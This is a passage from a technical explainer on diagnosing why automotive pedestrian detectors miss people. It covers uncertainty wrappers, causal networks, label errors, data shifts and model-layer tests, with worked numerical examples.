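If people can recognise a pedestrian in the very image that the detector received, the image contained enough information, and the fault probably lies in the data or the model. Suppose the team in the worked example shows reviewers the images of its 160 missed pedestrians, mixed with 160 similar images that contain nobody. The reviewers report a person in 124 of the first group and 16 of the second. They therefore say "person" in 10% of cases where nobody is there, so some of the 124 will be lucky guesses. A standard correction for guessing gives

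(0.775 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.75

About 120 of the 160 missed people were recognisable. For these, the team can largely rule out an image that contained too little information.

Human reviewers can judge an image to be clearer than it is, because they know that a dark shape at a bus stop is probably someone waiting, and in a video they notice movement that a single frame does not show. They should therefore see one frame at the resolution the network receives, without knowing whether it contains a person. They can first judge a crop around the possible pedestrian and then the whole frame. If they recognise the person only in the whole frame, they are relying on the surroundings, which the network also receives and might learn to use.

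A person's failure to recognise someone in an image is weaker evidence, because the camera may have recorded differences in brightness that are too small to see on a screen. The team should raise the contrast of such images and try other networks on them before it attributes the failure to the camera.

### Uncertainty wrappers

Paired tests look for causes, whereas an uncertainty wrapper applies the onion model to estimate how likely the current output is to be wrong. Gerber and colleagues describe how developers build one:

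1. They choose quality factors, which are conditions that may affect the detector within its scope, such as rain, darkness or distance. A rain sensor or a second network may measure them.
2. They record these factors for many outputs, together with whether each output was correct. A decision tree then divides the cases by simple questions, such as whether it is raining and whether the person is more than 15 metres away. Each end point, or leaf, collects cases with a similar error rate.
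3. They count the errors in each leaf again on a new dataset that represents the intended scope, and calculate an upper bound on the error rate.
4. A scope model checks factors such as the vehicle's GPS position and estimates the probability that the vehicle is outside its scope.
5. The wrapper combines this probability with the bound from the leaf.

Suppose one leaf covers pedestrians more than 15 metres away in the rain. The new dataset has 400 such cases, and the detector was wrong in 60 of them, or 15%. With the usual approximation, the upper bound at 99% confidence is

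0.15 + 2.33 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.192

The wrapper thus reports an uncertainty of 19.2% instead of 15%. If there is also a 1% chance that the vehicle is outside its scope, the cautious calculation from the onion model gives a combined estimate of 0.99 × 19.2% + 1%, or 20.0%. At 99.99% confidence, the level Gerber and colleagues used, the bound from the leaf would be 21.6%. All these bounds are too low if many of the 400 cases are neighbouring frames of the same few people.

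A leaf with few cases cannot support a low upper bound on its error rate. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, built wrappers for networks that identify types of blood cell. They removed leaves with fewer than 200 cases for one cell type and fewer than 50 for the others. Even if a leaf with 50 cases contains no errors, the upper bound on its error rate at 99% confidence is 1 − 0.01^(1/50), or 8.8%, compared with 2.3% for a leaf with 200 cases.

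Jöckel and colleagues did not build a scope model, because all their samples, taken from 100 healthy donors, were within the intended scope. A laboratory that used the networks on samples from patients with blood disorders would need one, since those patients' cells may look different from any in the study.

### A measured evaluation, and the problem of hard boundaries

A decision tree's uncertainty estimate can change abruptly. If one leaf ends at 15 metres, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres may get an uncertainty of 6% and one at 15.1 metres an uncertainty of 20%. The image doesn't change in any important way over those 20 centimetres, and a slightly wrong distance measurement can put the pedestrian in the wrong leaf.

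Gerber and colleagues tested five ways to soften these boundaries. A random forest averages many trees that have their boundaries in different places. Fuzzy trees let a case belong partly to several leaves, so that a pedestrian halfway between the two leaves above would get (6% + 20%)/2, or 13%. Soft trees do something similar with a smooth S-shaped curve at each question. Of the other two methods, one averages several fuzzy trees and the other averages several soft trees.

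They took the weather for their simulated calibration and test data from ten years of German records. The test data contained 400,884 cases. They measured the estimates with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and what happened (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output). Lower scores are better. The score is the sum of unspecificity, which is high if the estimates fail to separate risky cases from safe ones, and unreliability, which is high if the estimates do not match the actual error rates:

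| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.113 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.123 |
| Several fuzzy trees | 0.138 | 0.004 | 0.134 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.000 | 0.162 |
| Several soft trees | 0.163 | 0.000 | 0.163 |

A wrapper that gave every case the same average uncertainty would have an error score of 0.203, and the ordinary tree's score is about 40% lower. The 0.203 is the detector's error rate multiplied by its rate of correct outputs, so the detector was wrong about 28% of the time, assuming it was right more often than not.

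The random forest scores slightly better than the tree, but Gerber and colleagues found that all the softer methods tended to underestimate the chance of an error, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The softer methods also take longer to calculate and are harder to explain. To understand one estimate from a fuzzy tree with eight levels of questions, an engineer may have to look at up to 256 leaves, compared with one for an ordinary tree.

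The difference in unreliability may be partly an effect of the calculation. Splitting the Brier score usually means grouping cases with the same estimate and comparing that estimate with the group's actual error rate. An ordinary tree produces a few large groups, but a soft tree may give almost every case its own value. A group of one always has an error rate of 0% or 100%, so its estimate looks perfectly specific and badly calibrated. The soft trees' unspecificity of almost zero fits this pattern. The total Brier scores do not have this problem, and they are still worse for the fuzzy and soft trees than for the ordinary one.

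### The SET framework

A wrapper uses only the factors that its developers give it. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) offers a way to list them. SET stands for self (the vehicle and its sensors), environment (the surroundings) and target (the object the vehicle has to perceive).

Engineers first draw a state tree, which lists the possible sources of trouble under these three headings, together with properties such as the camera's settings or the density of fog. They then draw a factor tree to show how the sources combine. Glare, for example, arises when sunlight from the environment shines into the camera and hides the target. Finally, they build a perceptual factor model, which may be a neural network or a statistical model, to calculate the probability of a detection from the state of the sources or the strength of the factors.

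Williams illustrates this with a photograph of traffic in haze in which the YOLOv8 detector missed a car. The factor tree lists motion blur, glare from headlights and low light as possible factors, and traces them to the camera, the car, the mist and the sun. The example is not a measured case study and does not establish which factor caused the miss.

The trees help teams plan paired tests. A team that suspects glare can shade the camera, wait for the sun to move, or film a target with its headlights off, and each of these changes a different source. But the trees have no branch for the training set. A model that predicts fewer detections in fog describes how one detector performs in fog, and the drop could occur because fog hides the cars or because the training set contained little fog.

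### Adee's causal networks

*Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) combines expert judgement with recorded data. Experts choose a type of error, such as missed vehicles, and list conditions that may trigger it. They draw these as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The data then supplies a probability for each arrow. For example, if a lidar missed 120 of 400 heavily obscured cars, the probability of missing such a car is 0.30.

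The network can answer two kinds of question. One is how often misses occur when it rains, which is an association. The other is how often they would occur if someone could make it rain and leave everything else alone, which is an intervention. The answers differ if something else affects both rain and misses. Suppose that it rains more at night on a certain route, and that darkness also makes people harder to detect:

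| | Pedestrians | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 540 | 4% |
| Day, rain | 60 | 8% |
| Night, dry | 160 | 12% |
| Night, rain | 240 | 16% |

The detector misses 14.4% of all pedestrians in the rain and 5.8% in dry weather, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. But most of the rain fell at night. To calculate the effect of an intervention, the network removes the arrow that leads into rain and gives day and night their normal shares, here 60% and 40%:

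- Rain: 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 16% = 11.2%
- Dry: 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 12% = 7.2%

Rain itself adds 4 points, less than half of the apparent difference. This estimate is right only if the experts drew the arrows correctly and left out no other common cause, such as heavier traffic in the rain.

Adee also uses the network to look for triggering conditions that nobody listed. The network predicts how often misses should occur in each recorded scene, and a statistical test picks out scenes that do not fit the prediction. Suppose the network gives a 1% probability of missing a nearby, fully visible car, but in one scene the lidar misses 4 of 20 such cars. If the misses were independent, the chance of 4 or more would be about 1 in 23,000. Experts then examine the scene, suggest a new condition, add it to the network and test again.

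In Adee's case study, lidars on a vehicle had to detect other vehicles. The first network included reflections, the weather, and whether a vehicle was obscured or only partly in view. The search led Adee to add traffic density. One scene in the thesis has other possible explanations, including cars loaded on a trailer and errors in the labels, so the cause of an unexpected scene may lie in the data layer instead of the input layer. The method also cannot find a condition that left no trace in the recordings, such as one the vehicles never met.

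### Why rain does not clear the data layer

A strong link between rain and missed detections could come from poor images, a shortage of wet scenes in the training set, or both. Turning off the rain in a simulator doesn't separate these causes, because a dry image is both clearer and more like the training images.

Testing with a better camera is also inconclusive, because it can recover pedestrians who were already recognisable in the original images. In the worked example, better images recovered 60 of the 160 missed pedestrians, while the reviewers could recognise about 120 of the 160 in the original images. Since 60 and 120 add up to 180, at least about 20 pedestrians must belong to both groups. The original images contained enough information for a human to recognise these pedestrians, but the network detected them only in the better images. Better training might also have recovered them.

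Adee's calculation can remove the effect of darkness from the effect of rain, but not the effect of the training set, because every miss in the records comes from a detector trained on the same images. To measure the training set's effect, the team has to change the training set.

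## Tests of the data layer

A training set can cause a detector to miss people if its labels are wrong, if it contains too few examples of some case, or if it differs from what the vehicle encounters on the road. Leakage, an overlap between the training and test data, doesn't cause misses but hides them during testing. With any of these four problems, the detector may pass its tests and then miss people on the road.

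| Problem | Symptom | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Far more misses on new drives than on the test set | Keep whole drives apart, retrain and compare | Keep the new division and report the new miss rate |
| Wrong training labels | The detector repeats the annotators' mistakes | Relabel, retrain and compare | Correct the labels and the instructions to annotators |
| Rare or missing cases | Misses concentrate where training examples are few | Add targeted data, and separately the same amount of random data | Record more of those cases |
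| Difference from operation | More misses on the road than in held-back recordings | Divide the increase by type of difference | Reweight, relabel, add a sensor or record new data |

The last two problems overlap, because a case that is common on the road and absent from the training set belongs to both.

### Leakage

In driving data, leakage usually happens when a team splits neighbouring frames at random between the training and test sets, so that the same people appear in both. It also happens when a team tries 30 versions of a detector and keeps the one with the best test score, or when a network was pretrained on public images that included the test images.

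A first check needs no retraining. Suppose 1,200 of 2,000 test pedestrians also appear in a training frame, and the detector misses 36 of them (3%). It misses 104 of the other 800 (13%). The overall miss rate of 7% then says little about strangers. The 800 might be harder to see for some other reason, however, so the team should also keep whole drives on one side of the division, retrain, and compare the result with entirely new drives. Two possible outcomes:

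| | Frames divided at random | Whole drives kept apart | New drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly leakage | 7% | 13% | 13.5% |
| Mostly a real difference | 7% | 7.5% | 13.5% |

In the top row, the detector was never as good as the first test suggested. In the bottom row, it handles unfamiliar drives from the original collection, so the new drives must differ from that collection, such as in season or city.

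The team should remove leakage between the training and test sets before running the other tests in this layer, even though removing it does not improve the detector. With leakage, the network can score better on the test set by memorising training data, so a change that only helps it memorise would look like a repair.

### Wrong training labels

Errors in the training labels, unlike errors in the test labels, produce real misses on the road, for example when the network has learned to treat people whom the training labels omit as background.

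To test for label errors, the team draws a random sample of training images from the condition where the detector fails, and new annotators label them without seeing the old labels. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how common the errors are, but not whether they cause the misses. The team therefore corrects the labels for that condition, retrains the same architecture on the same images, and counts how many of the missed people the detector now finds. The team also needs several training runs on the old labels, because the random starting point affects which people a network finds. If those runs miss between 154 and 166 people, a run on corrected labels that misses 156 is no evidence of an improvement.

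*Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind on KITTI, with only a tenth of the data labelled. The researchers gave 20% of the objects a random wrong class, trained a detector, then corrected most of the errors and trained again:

| Training labels | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| With 20% random class errors | 35.9 |
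| After correction | 42.6 |
| Original | 47.2 |

The errors reduced performance by about 11 points, and the correction recovered 59% of that loss. Label accuracy stayed about 4% below the original, and the remaining errors still reduced performance by 4.6 points.

Correcting labels can improve a detector more than collecting more images. In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023), a detector trained on 6,227 images with unmodified labels from the driving dataset BDD scored 0.8 points higher than one trained on 12,454 images with simulated label errors.

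Studies disagree about which label errors do the most harm. In *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022), wrong classes did the most, followed by boxes around nothing and then missing boxes. For tiny objects in aerial photographs, *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise* (2024) found that missing or extra labels lowered the score by less than 2 points even at a noise level of 60%, while box errors at a 30% level nearly halved it. This is plausible, since an error of a few pixels matters most for small boxes. But in brain scans, according to *Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage for Trauma Patients* (2024), unmarked bleeds did more damage than badly placed boxes. A team therefore has to run the experiment on its own data rather than rely on a ranking from someone else's.

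Most of these experiments use random errors, whereas real annotators tend to make the same mistake repeatedly, and a network can learn a consistent mistake as if it were a rule. In their 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues trained three detectors on the original labels of three datasets and again on their own, more complete labels. They then scored both versions against both sets of labels. The table gives the range of changes in average precision, in points, from switching to the new training labels:

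| Dataset | Scored on the old labels | Scored on the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | −44.0 to −36.3 | +27.5 to +34.1 |
| Cityscapes | −0.5 to +0.7 | +0.4 to +1.5 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday photographs) | −2.7 to +0.1 | +0.3 to +1.8 |

On KITTI, each detector scored far higher against labels that followed the same rules as its training labels. Part of this gap comes from the regions that KITTI's annotators deliberately left unlabelled. The scores alone can't show which training labels produce the better detector, and Penquitt and colleagues say that finding out would take a third set of labels or another task. For a safety case, the third set should follow the definition of a pedestrian in the safety requirements.

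Software can help find the errors in a large training set, but the choice of detector matters. Penquitt and colleagues took every detection that matched no label and ranked them by confidence. At the best cut-off, Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, found 62% of KITTI's label errors, and 57% of the boxes it flagged were real errors. For Cascade R-CNN, which they had trained on KITTI, the figures were 30% and 28%. The two networks differ in design, but one likely reason for the gap is that a detector trained on incomplete labels learns the omissions it should find.

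Misplaced bounding boxes are harder to find than wrong class labels. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) reports that its method reliably exposed class errors but often missed position errors, and that false alarms dominated when errors were few. The method in *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* did no better than chance on slightly shifted or resized boxes. If such a tool finds no errors, that is therefore weak evidence that the boxes are in the right place.

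### Rare cases, and targeted against random data

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-stage process for building a safety case, including a stage for defining what the data must contain. If verification reveals conditions in which the model breaks a safety requirement, developers could, in the paper's example, reconsider the robustness requirements and gather more data.

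More data can help simply because there is more of it. To find out whether a particular case was missing, the team has to compare targeted data with the same amount of random data. Suppose a training set has 100,000 labelled pedestrians, of whom 1,000 appear in night rain, and the detector misses 200 of 1,000 test pedestrians in night rain. The team trains two more versions:

| Training set | Night-rain examples | Misses out of 1,000 |
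|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 200 |
| Plus 15,000 random pedestrians | 1,150 | 192 |
| Plus 15,000 pedestrians in night rain | 16,000 | 110 |

The network recovers 8 people with the random data and 90 with the targeted data, so about 82 of the recoveries depend on what the new images show. If both additions had recovered 90, the network would have been short of examples in general. If neither had helped, the number of examples would probably not be the problem. Collecting 15,000 night-rain examples by random recording would mean recording about 1.5 million pedestrians, since only one in a hundred appears in night rain.

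All three versions need the same number of training steps; otherwise the larger sets may look better only because the network trained for longer. The new examples also have to come from many drives, because neighbouring frames of the same person add little new information.

### When more data will not reach the target

Before filming more, the team can train on parts of what it already has and extend the trend. A common formula for such a learning curve is

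error = a + b × n^(−c)

Here n is the number of training examples, a is the error that remains however large n becomes, b sets the size of the removable part, and c sets how fast that part shrinks. In the example, the team trains on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 night-rain pedestrians:

| Night-rain examples | Miss rate | Part above 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 12 points |
| 4,000 | 14% | 6 points |
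| 16,000 | 11% | 3 points |
| 64,000 (predicted) | 9.5% | 1.5 points |
| 256,000 (predicted) | 8.75% | 0.75 points |

Each fourfold increase in examples halves the part of the miss rate above 8%, so a = 8%, c = 0.5 and b is about 3.8 when the miss rate is written as a fraction. A 10% target is 2 points above the 8% floor, compared with 3 points at 16,000 examples, so reaching it takes 16,000 × (3/2)² = 36,000 examples. No amount of similar data will reach a 6% target, because it is below the floor.

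The floor is an extrapolation and can be badly wrong. For three training sets that grow by a constant factor, with errors e1, e2 and e3, it is

a = (e1 × e3 − e2²) / (e1 + e3 − 2 × e2)

With 20%, 14% and 11%, this gives a floor of 8%, above the 6% target. If the last figure had been 10%, the floor would be 2%, and about 171,000 examples would reach the target. With 1,000 test pedestrians, the 95% interval around 11% extends almost 2 points either way, so the team can't yet tell whether more data would be enough. It needs a larger test set and more points on the curve before it gives up on data or pays for another year of filming.

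An error floor, even when measured well, applies only to one combination of images, labels and network. People hidden by spray, consistent label errors and a network that is too small can all raise it. A high floor is therefore a reason to stop collecting the same kind of data, but it does not show what to change instead.

### Splitting the effect of a shift into three parts

When a detector does worse on the road than on held-out recordings from its training collection, the two sets of scenes differ. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits the increase in error into the parts due to a change in the mix of familiar cases, a change in the relation between input and label, and cases that were rare or absent in training.

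Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q that of the road. R_P(x) is the average error on inputs of type x in the training collection, and R_Q(x) is the same for the road. The difficulty is that nobody can compare the two error rates in rain if the training collection has no rain. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to types that are common in both:

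s(x) is proportional to p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

A type that is absent from either side gets no weight. Writing E_S for an average over this shared mix, they go from the training error to the road error in three steps:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel. In this invented example, the training collection contains no rain:

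| Condition | Share in training | Share on the road | Shared mix | Miss rate, training collection | Miss rate, road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 60% | 30% | 50% | 4% | 5% |
| Dry night | 40% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 13% |
| Rain | 0% | 30% | 0% | – | 30% |

For the shared mix, dry days get 0.6 × 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.2 and dry nights get 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.2, so each makes up half. The four averages are:

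- Training error on the training mix: 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 10% = 6.4%.
- Training error on the shared mix: 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 10% = 7.0%.
- Road error on the shared mix: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 13% = 9.0%.
- Road error on the road mix: 0.3 × 5% + 0.4 × 13% + 0.3 × 30% = 15.7%.

The changed mix of familiar cases accounts for 0.6 points of the 9.3-point increase, the changed relation for 2.0, and the rare or absent cases for 6.7. The team should record rain first.

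The 2.0 points are harder to explain, because the detector does worse in conditions that the table records as the same. The annotators of the road recordings may have followed a different labelling rule, the cameras on the road may be out of alignment, or the road may differ in something the table leaves out, such as street lighting. Only some of these causes belong to the data layer.

Images seldom come with a complete table of conditions. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to predict whether an input came from the training collection or the target. In the example, where the target is the road, an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers from each side would give a dry day a 1/3 probability of coming from the road, a dry night 1/2 and rain 1. Weighting each training example by this probability, and each road example by one minus it, produces the shared mix on both sides.

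Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job:

| Training data | Changed mix | Changed relation | Rare or absent cases | Repair | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education levels; target Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education levels | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to age 25; target all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Train on all ages | 66% → 73% |
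| Too many people up to age 25; target all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

In the first row, education levels differ between the states and affect employment, but the model could not use them. The difference therefore appeared as a changed relation, and adding education to the data removed most of that apparent change. A missing sensor could have the same effect in perception.

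The last row shows why the repair should not be chosen from the largest part alone. Reweighting the old data was enough, even though rare cases accounted for 5.2 points, which would suggest collecting new data. Cai and colleagues say that the division between the changed mix and the rare cases can be somewhat arbitrary.

Their experiment on satellite images shows another limit of the decomposition. If an engineer describes inputs by the features of the network under investigation, the decomposition measures that network as well as the data. They used the same images to compare ordinary training with DANN, which trains a network so that its internal features look alike for old and new images, and they described each image by those features. With ordinary training, nearly all of the 7.4-point drop came from changes in which features occurred. With DANN, 5.3 points of the roughly 7.0-point drop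 came from a changed relation between features and labels.

The method also requires some overlap between the two datasets and an error measure that is an average over examples, such as the miss rate, where each labelled pedestrian is one example. Average precision is unsuitable because it depends on how the detector ranks all its detections.

### Attribution with a causal graph

A team may want a finer division than three parts, for example into time of day, weather and traffic. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) start from a causal graph, a diagram of causes and effects like Adee's. Each variable has a distribution given its causes, such as the chance of rain at a given time of day. They calculate how performance would change if only some of these distributions changed from old to new, and use Shapley values to divide the total performance change among the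 distributions. They estimate performance for each combination by reweighting existing examples, so they don't need to retrain the model.

The graph has to be right. This case uses the miss rates from the example of Adee's method: 4% on dry days, 8% on rainy days, 12% on dry nights and 16% on rainy nights. As in that example, it rains 10% of the time by day and 60% of the time at night, both in the training collection and on the road. The collection and the road differ only in their share of night scenes, which is 10% in the collection and 40% on the road. The miss rate therefore rises from 5.4% to 8.4%. If the graph has an arrow from time of day to rain, the method correctly attributes all 3.0 points to time of day.

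If an engineer draws the arrow the other way, the method uses how often it rains overall, which rose from 15% to 30%, and how often it is night in each kind of weather, which also rose. Changing only the frequency of rain raises the miss rate by 1.0 point, and changing only the share of night scenes within each kind of weather raises it by 1.7. The Shapley values are 1.2 points for rain and 1.8 for time of day. The engineer might then send a crew to film rainy days, although rain is no more common at any hour than before.

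Both graphs fit the recordings equally well, so the mistake would not show in the data. Zhang and colleagues say that observations alone are generally not enough to learn the direction of the arrows. Common sense is enough here, since rain does not cause nightfall. It helps less with variables such as traffic density and vehicle speed, because each can affect the other.

The method also assumes that the graph includes every relevant variable and that the training data includes some examples of every case on the road. If the data contains no rain, reweighting its examples cannot make it represent a rainy road. The three-part decomposition covers such cases, so it suits a team that suspects something is missing from its training set.

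In their main case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care. They used data from hospitals in the American Midwest, after removing some of the older patients, and applied the model to hospitals in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older patients from the Midwest to the training set improved performance in the South by 10.8% and cut the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than adding the 250 available Southern records or training on those records alone. Zhang and colleagues had created part of the age difference themselves, so the result confirms that the method can find a known shift. It also shows that targeted data from the old source can help more than a little data from the new one.

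They also applied the method to microscope images from five hospitals, where a model had to recognise tumour tissue. The method attributed most of the drop in accuracy between hospitals to differences in the images, and little to differences in the relation between images and labels. This test and the satellite test both concern classification. A detector also has to place boxes, and neither paper attributes a detector's misses.

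Both methods explain only a difference between two datasets. If a detector misses 15% of pedestrians in its training collection and 15% on the road, under the same conditions, the methods have no difference to explain, even if wrong training labels cause most of the misses in both.

### Why a successful data repair does not clear the model

Suppose adding 15,000 examples of pedestrians in night rain reduces the miss rate from 20% to 11%. The team has shown that the old network needed more examples, but another network might have needed fewer. If a network already trained on millions of street scenes missed only 11% with the original 1,000 night-rain examples, changing the model would have worked as well as adding data.

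*Universal Noise Annotation* (2023) traced the development of object detectors and found that most newer designs perform better than older ones when trained on labels that contain errors. Detectors based on the transformer, a type of neural network, were more robust to these errors. A team with an old detector might therefore recover many misses by correcting its labels, but it might recover some of the same misses by replacing the detector instead.

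The data and the model are then both root causes in the sense used here, because correcting either would remove the insufficiency. The team can record that the new data repaired the failure, but to claim that the data was the only cause, it would also have to show that other models trained on the old set fail in the same way. If one of them doesn't, the team may be able to use that model instead of filming thousands of people in the rain.

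## Tests of the model layer

The 40 misses that remained in the worked example could come from the model, or from flaws in the images or data that the team's substitutes did not correct. To show that the model is at fault, the team has to change something in it, keep the images and training data fixed, and recover the misses.

"The model" is also too vague a label to guide a repair. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, distinguish limitations that come from a network's nature, such as its architecture, from those that come from nurture, such as biased data, poor labels or insufficient training. They consider the first kind harder to fix. A trained network can show either kind, and biased data and poor labels belong to the data layer. Even within the model layer, the repair might be a new architecture, longer training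 or one changed setting in the post-processing. These five tests help to tell them apart:

| Test | Evidence for a cause in this part | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the post-processing | Misses disappear with no loss of precision | The network never produced a correct box |
| Compare the development and vehicle versions | Only the vehicle version misses certain people | Both versions miss the same people |
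| Compare training and test error | The network also misses people in its own training images | It finds nearly everyone in the training images |
| Retrain with new random seeds | Different runs miss different people | Every run misses the same people |
| Change capacity or architecture | Another network finds the missed people after training on the same data | Several different networks miss them too |

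The first two tests come first because they need no retraining.

### Post-processing

A detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for each object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Suppose two people stand close together, and their correct boxes are each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, one 10 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 3,000 pixels out of 5,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. With the common limit of 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring box, and one person is missing from the output. With a limit of 0.7, it keeps both boxes, but it also keeps more duplicates.

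To test for this, the team saves every box the network produces before filtering, applies other filtering rules to the saved boxes, and compares the results at the same precision. If no saved box fits a missed person, no filtering rule can recover that detection.

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) measured how often suppression causes misses in two detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, on everyday photographs (COCO) and low-light pictures (ExDark). For about 7% of the missed objects on COCO and about 13% on ExDark, the detector had produced a correct box with a sufficient score, but the software deleted it in favour of a badly placed box with a higher score. Miller and colleagues attribute these misses to the classifier, because it scored the worse box higher. Possible fixes are better scores or a different suppression rule.

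### The version on the vehicle

According to Pavlitska and colleagues, compressing a network to fit the vehicle's processor typically costs accuracy or robustness, but they do not measure the loss. A team can measure it by changing one thing at a time, as in this invented example with the 980 pedestrians:

| Network | Computer | Frames | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Workstation | All, from storage | 160 |
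| Compressed | Workstation | All, from storage | 178 |
| Compressed | Vehicle processor | All, from storage | 181 |
| Compressed | Vehicle processor | At the camera's speed | 214 |

Compression adds 18 misses and the processor's arithmetic adds 3. The other 33 appear only when frames arrive at full speed, probably because the processor can't keep up and skips some of them. A smaller network might fix that, but retraining the same one would not. The team would have found none of these 54 misses by testing only the original network.

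The comparison has to include the condition in which the detector fails, since a compressed network may match the original in daylight but do worse in rain. It should also record the result for each person, because a net rise of 18 misses could mean that 40 people are newly missed and 22 are newly detected.

### Training error and test error

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) separates two ways in which a trained model can fall short. Let f* be the best possible predictor for the available inputs, h* the best that the chosen type of model could represent, and ĥ the one that training produced. If R is the error rate on new cases, then

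R(ĥ) − R(f*) = [R(ĥ) − R(h*)] + [R(h*) − R(f*)]

The first bracket is the loss from imperfect fitting, which more data or better training could reduce. The second is the loss from choosing the wrong type of model, and reducing it would require a different model. Nobody can calculate f* or h* for a pedestrian detector, but errors on the training images give some indication of which bracket is larger.

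Suppose a detector misses 16% of people in night rain on the test set. If it also misses 15% of such people in its training images, it has failed to learn its own training examples. The network may be too small, or the developers may have stopped training too early. Contradictory labels or people who are invisible in the images would have the same effect, so the team has to check for both first. If the detector misses only 1% in training, the network is unlikely to be too small. It has fitted its training examples without learning a rule that works on new ones, and the usual remedies are more varied data or stronger measures against memorisation.

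The team should count training errors against corrected labels, since the original ones would hide any omission that the network has learned.

Undertraining can also look like a shortage of data. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) trained networks on between 1% and 100% of several datasets, with proportionally more passes through the smaller subsets. They showed on a simple artificial dataset that the model underfits without these extra passes.

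### New random seeds

Suppose the team trains its detector five times on the same images, from different random starting points, and the runs miss an average of 160 of the 980 pedestrians. All five runs miss the same 118 pedestrians. Another 84 are missed in some runs and found in others, and they account for the remaining 42 misses in an average run.

Those 42 depend on chance in training. The team might recover some of them by combining several networks, training for longer or adding data that leaves less room for different solutions. The other 118 probably have a more stable cause, which may still be in the model. All five runs share an architecture, a training set and a camera, so if the architecture shrinks images too much, every run will miss the same distant child. If the runs also start from the same pretrained weights, they share whatever those weights contain, and their agreement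 is weaker evidence of a cause outside the model.

### Capacity and architecture

The next step is to train a larger network, or one of a different design, on the same images and labels. Miller and colleagues did this with the backbone, the part of a detector that extracts visual features. ResNet101 is a deeper version of ResNet50, and ResNeXt101 is a related design. The table gives the share of objects missed:

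| Detector and test set | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | ResNeXt101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 30.0% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 32.7% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, ExDark | 28.4% | 28.3% | 29.1% |
| RetinaNet, ExDark | 30.3% | 30.8% | 29.8% |

The larger backbones reduced misses by about 2 points on everyday photographs but made no consistent difference in low light. This is evidence against backbone capacity as the main cause of the low-light misses. It doesn't rule out the rest of the architecture, which stayed the same. Because all the detectors had trained on COCO, it also doesn't show whether the larger backbones would help if trained on more night images.

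For a fair test, each network needs its own tuning and several random seeds. A new backbone often comes with weights pretrained on different images, so switching to it changes the training data as well as the architecture.

### Vision-language models against conventional detectors

*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares networks that differ far more than these backbones. It tests ten general-purpose models, which accept images and answer in text, on the 1,126 frames of PeSOTIF, a dataset of unusual objects and difficult conditions such as rain, snow and glare. It compares their results with those of two specialised detectors, YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4.

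Gemini 3, the best of the ten, had a mean average precision of 0.695 at an IoU of 0.5, higher than either detector. In natural bad conditions, the leading vision-language models exceeded YOLOv5's recall by more than 25%. RT-DETRv4 placed its boxes slightly more accurately (0.420 against 0.407, averaged over stricter IoU limits). When the conditions were added to the images by hand, YOLOv5 had the highest precision and RT-DETRv4 the highest recall.

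This comparison does not show how much of the difference in scores is due to architecture. The vision-language models also differ from the detectors in size and training data, and some may have trained on PeSOTIF's images, since the dataset dates from 2023. They received a written prompt and a modified image, with a border and a ruler along two edges to help them read coordinates. The ranking depended on the ruler, because without it Gemini 3's score dropped from 0.695 to 0.525 and RT-DETRv4 beat every vision-language model on every measure.

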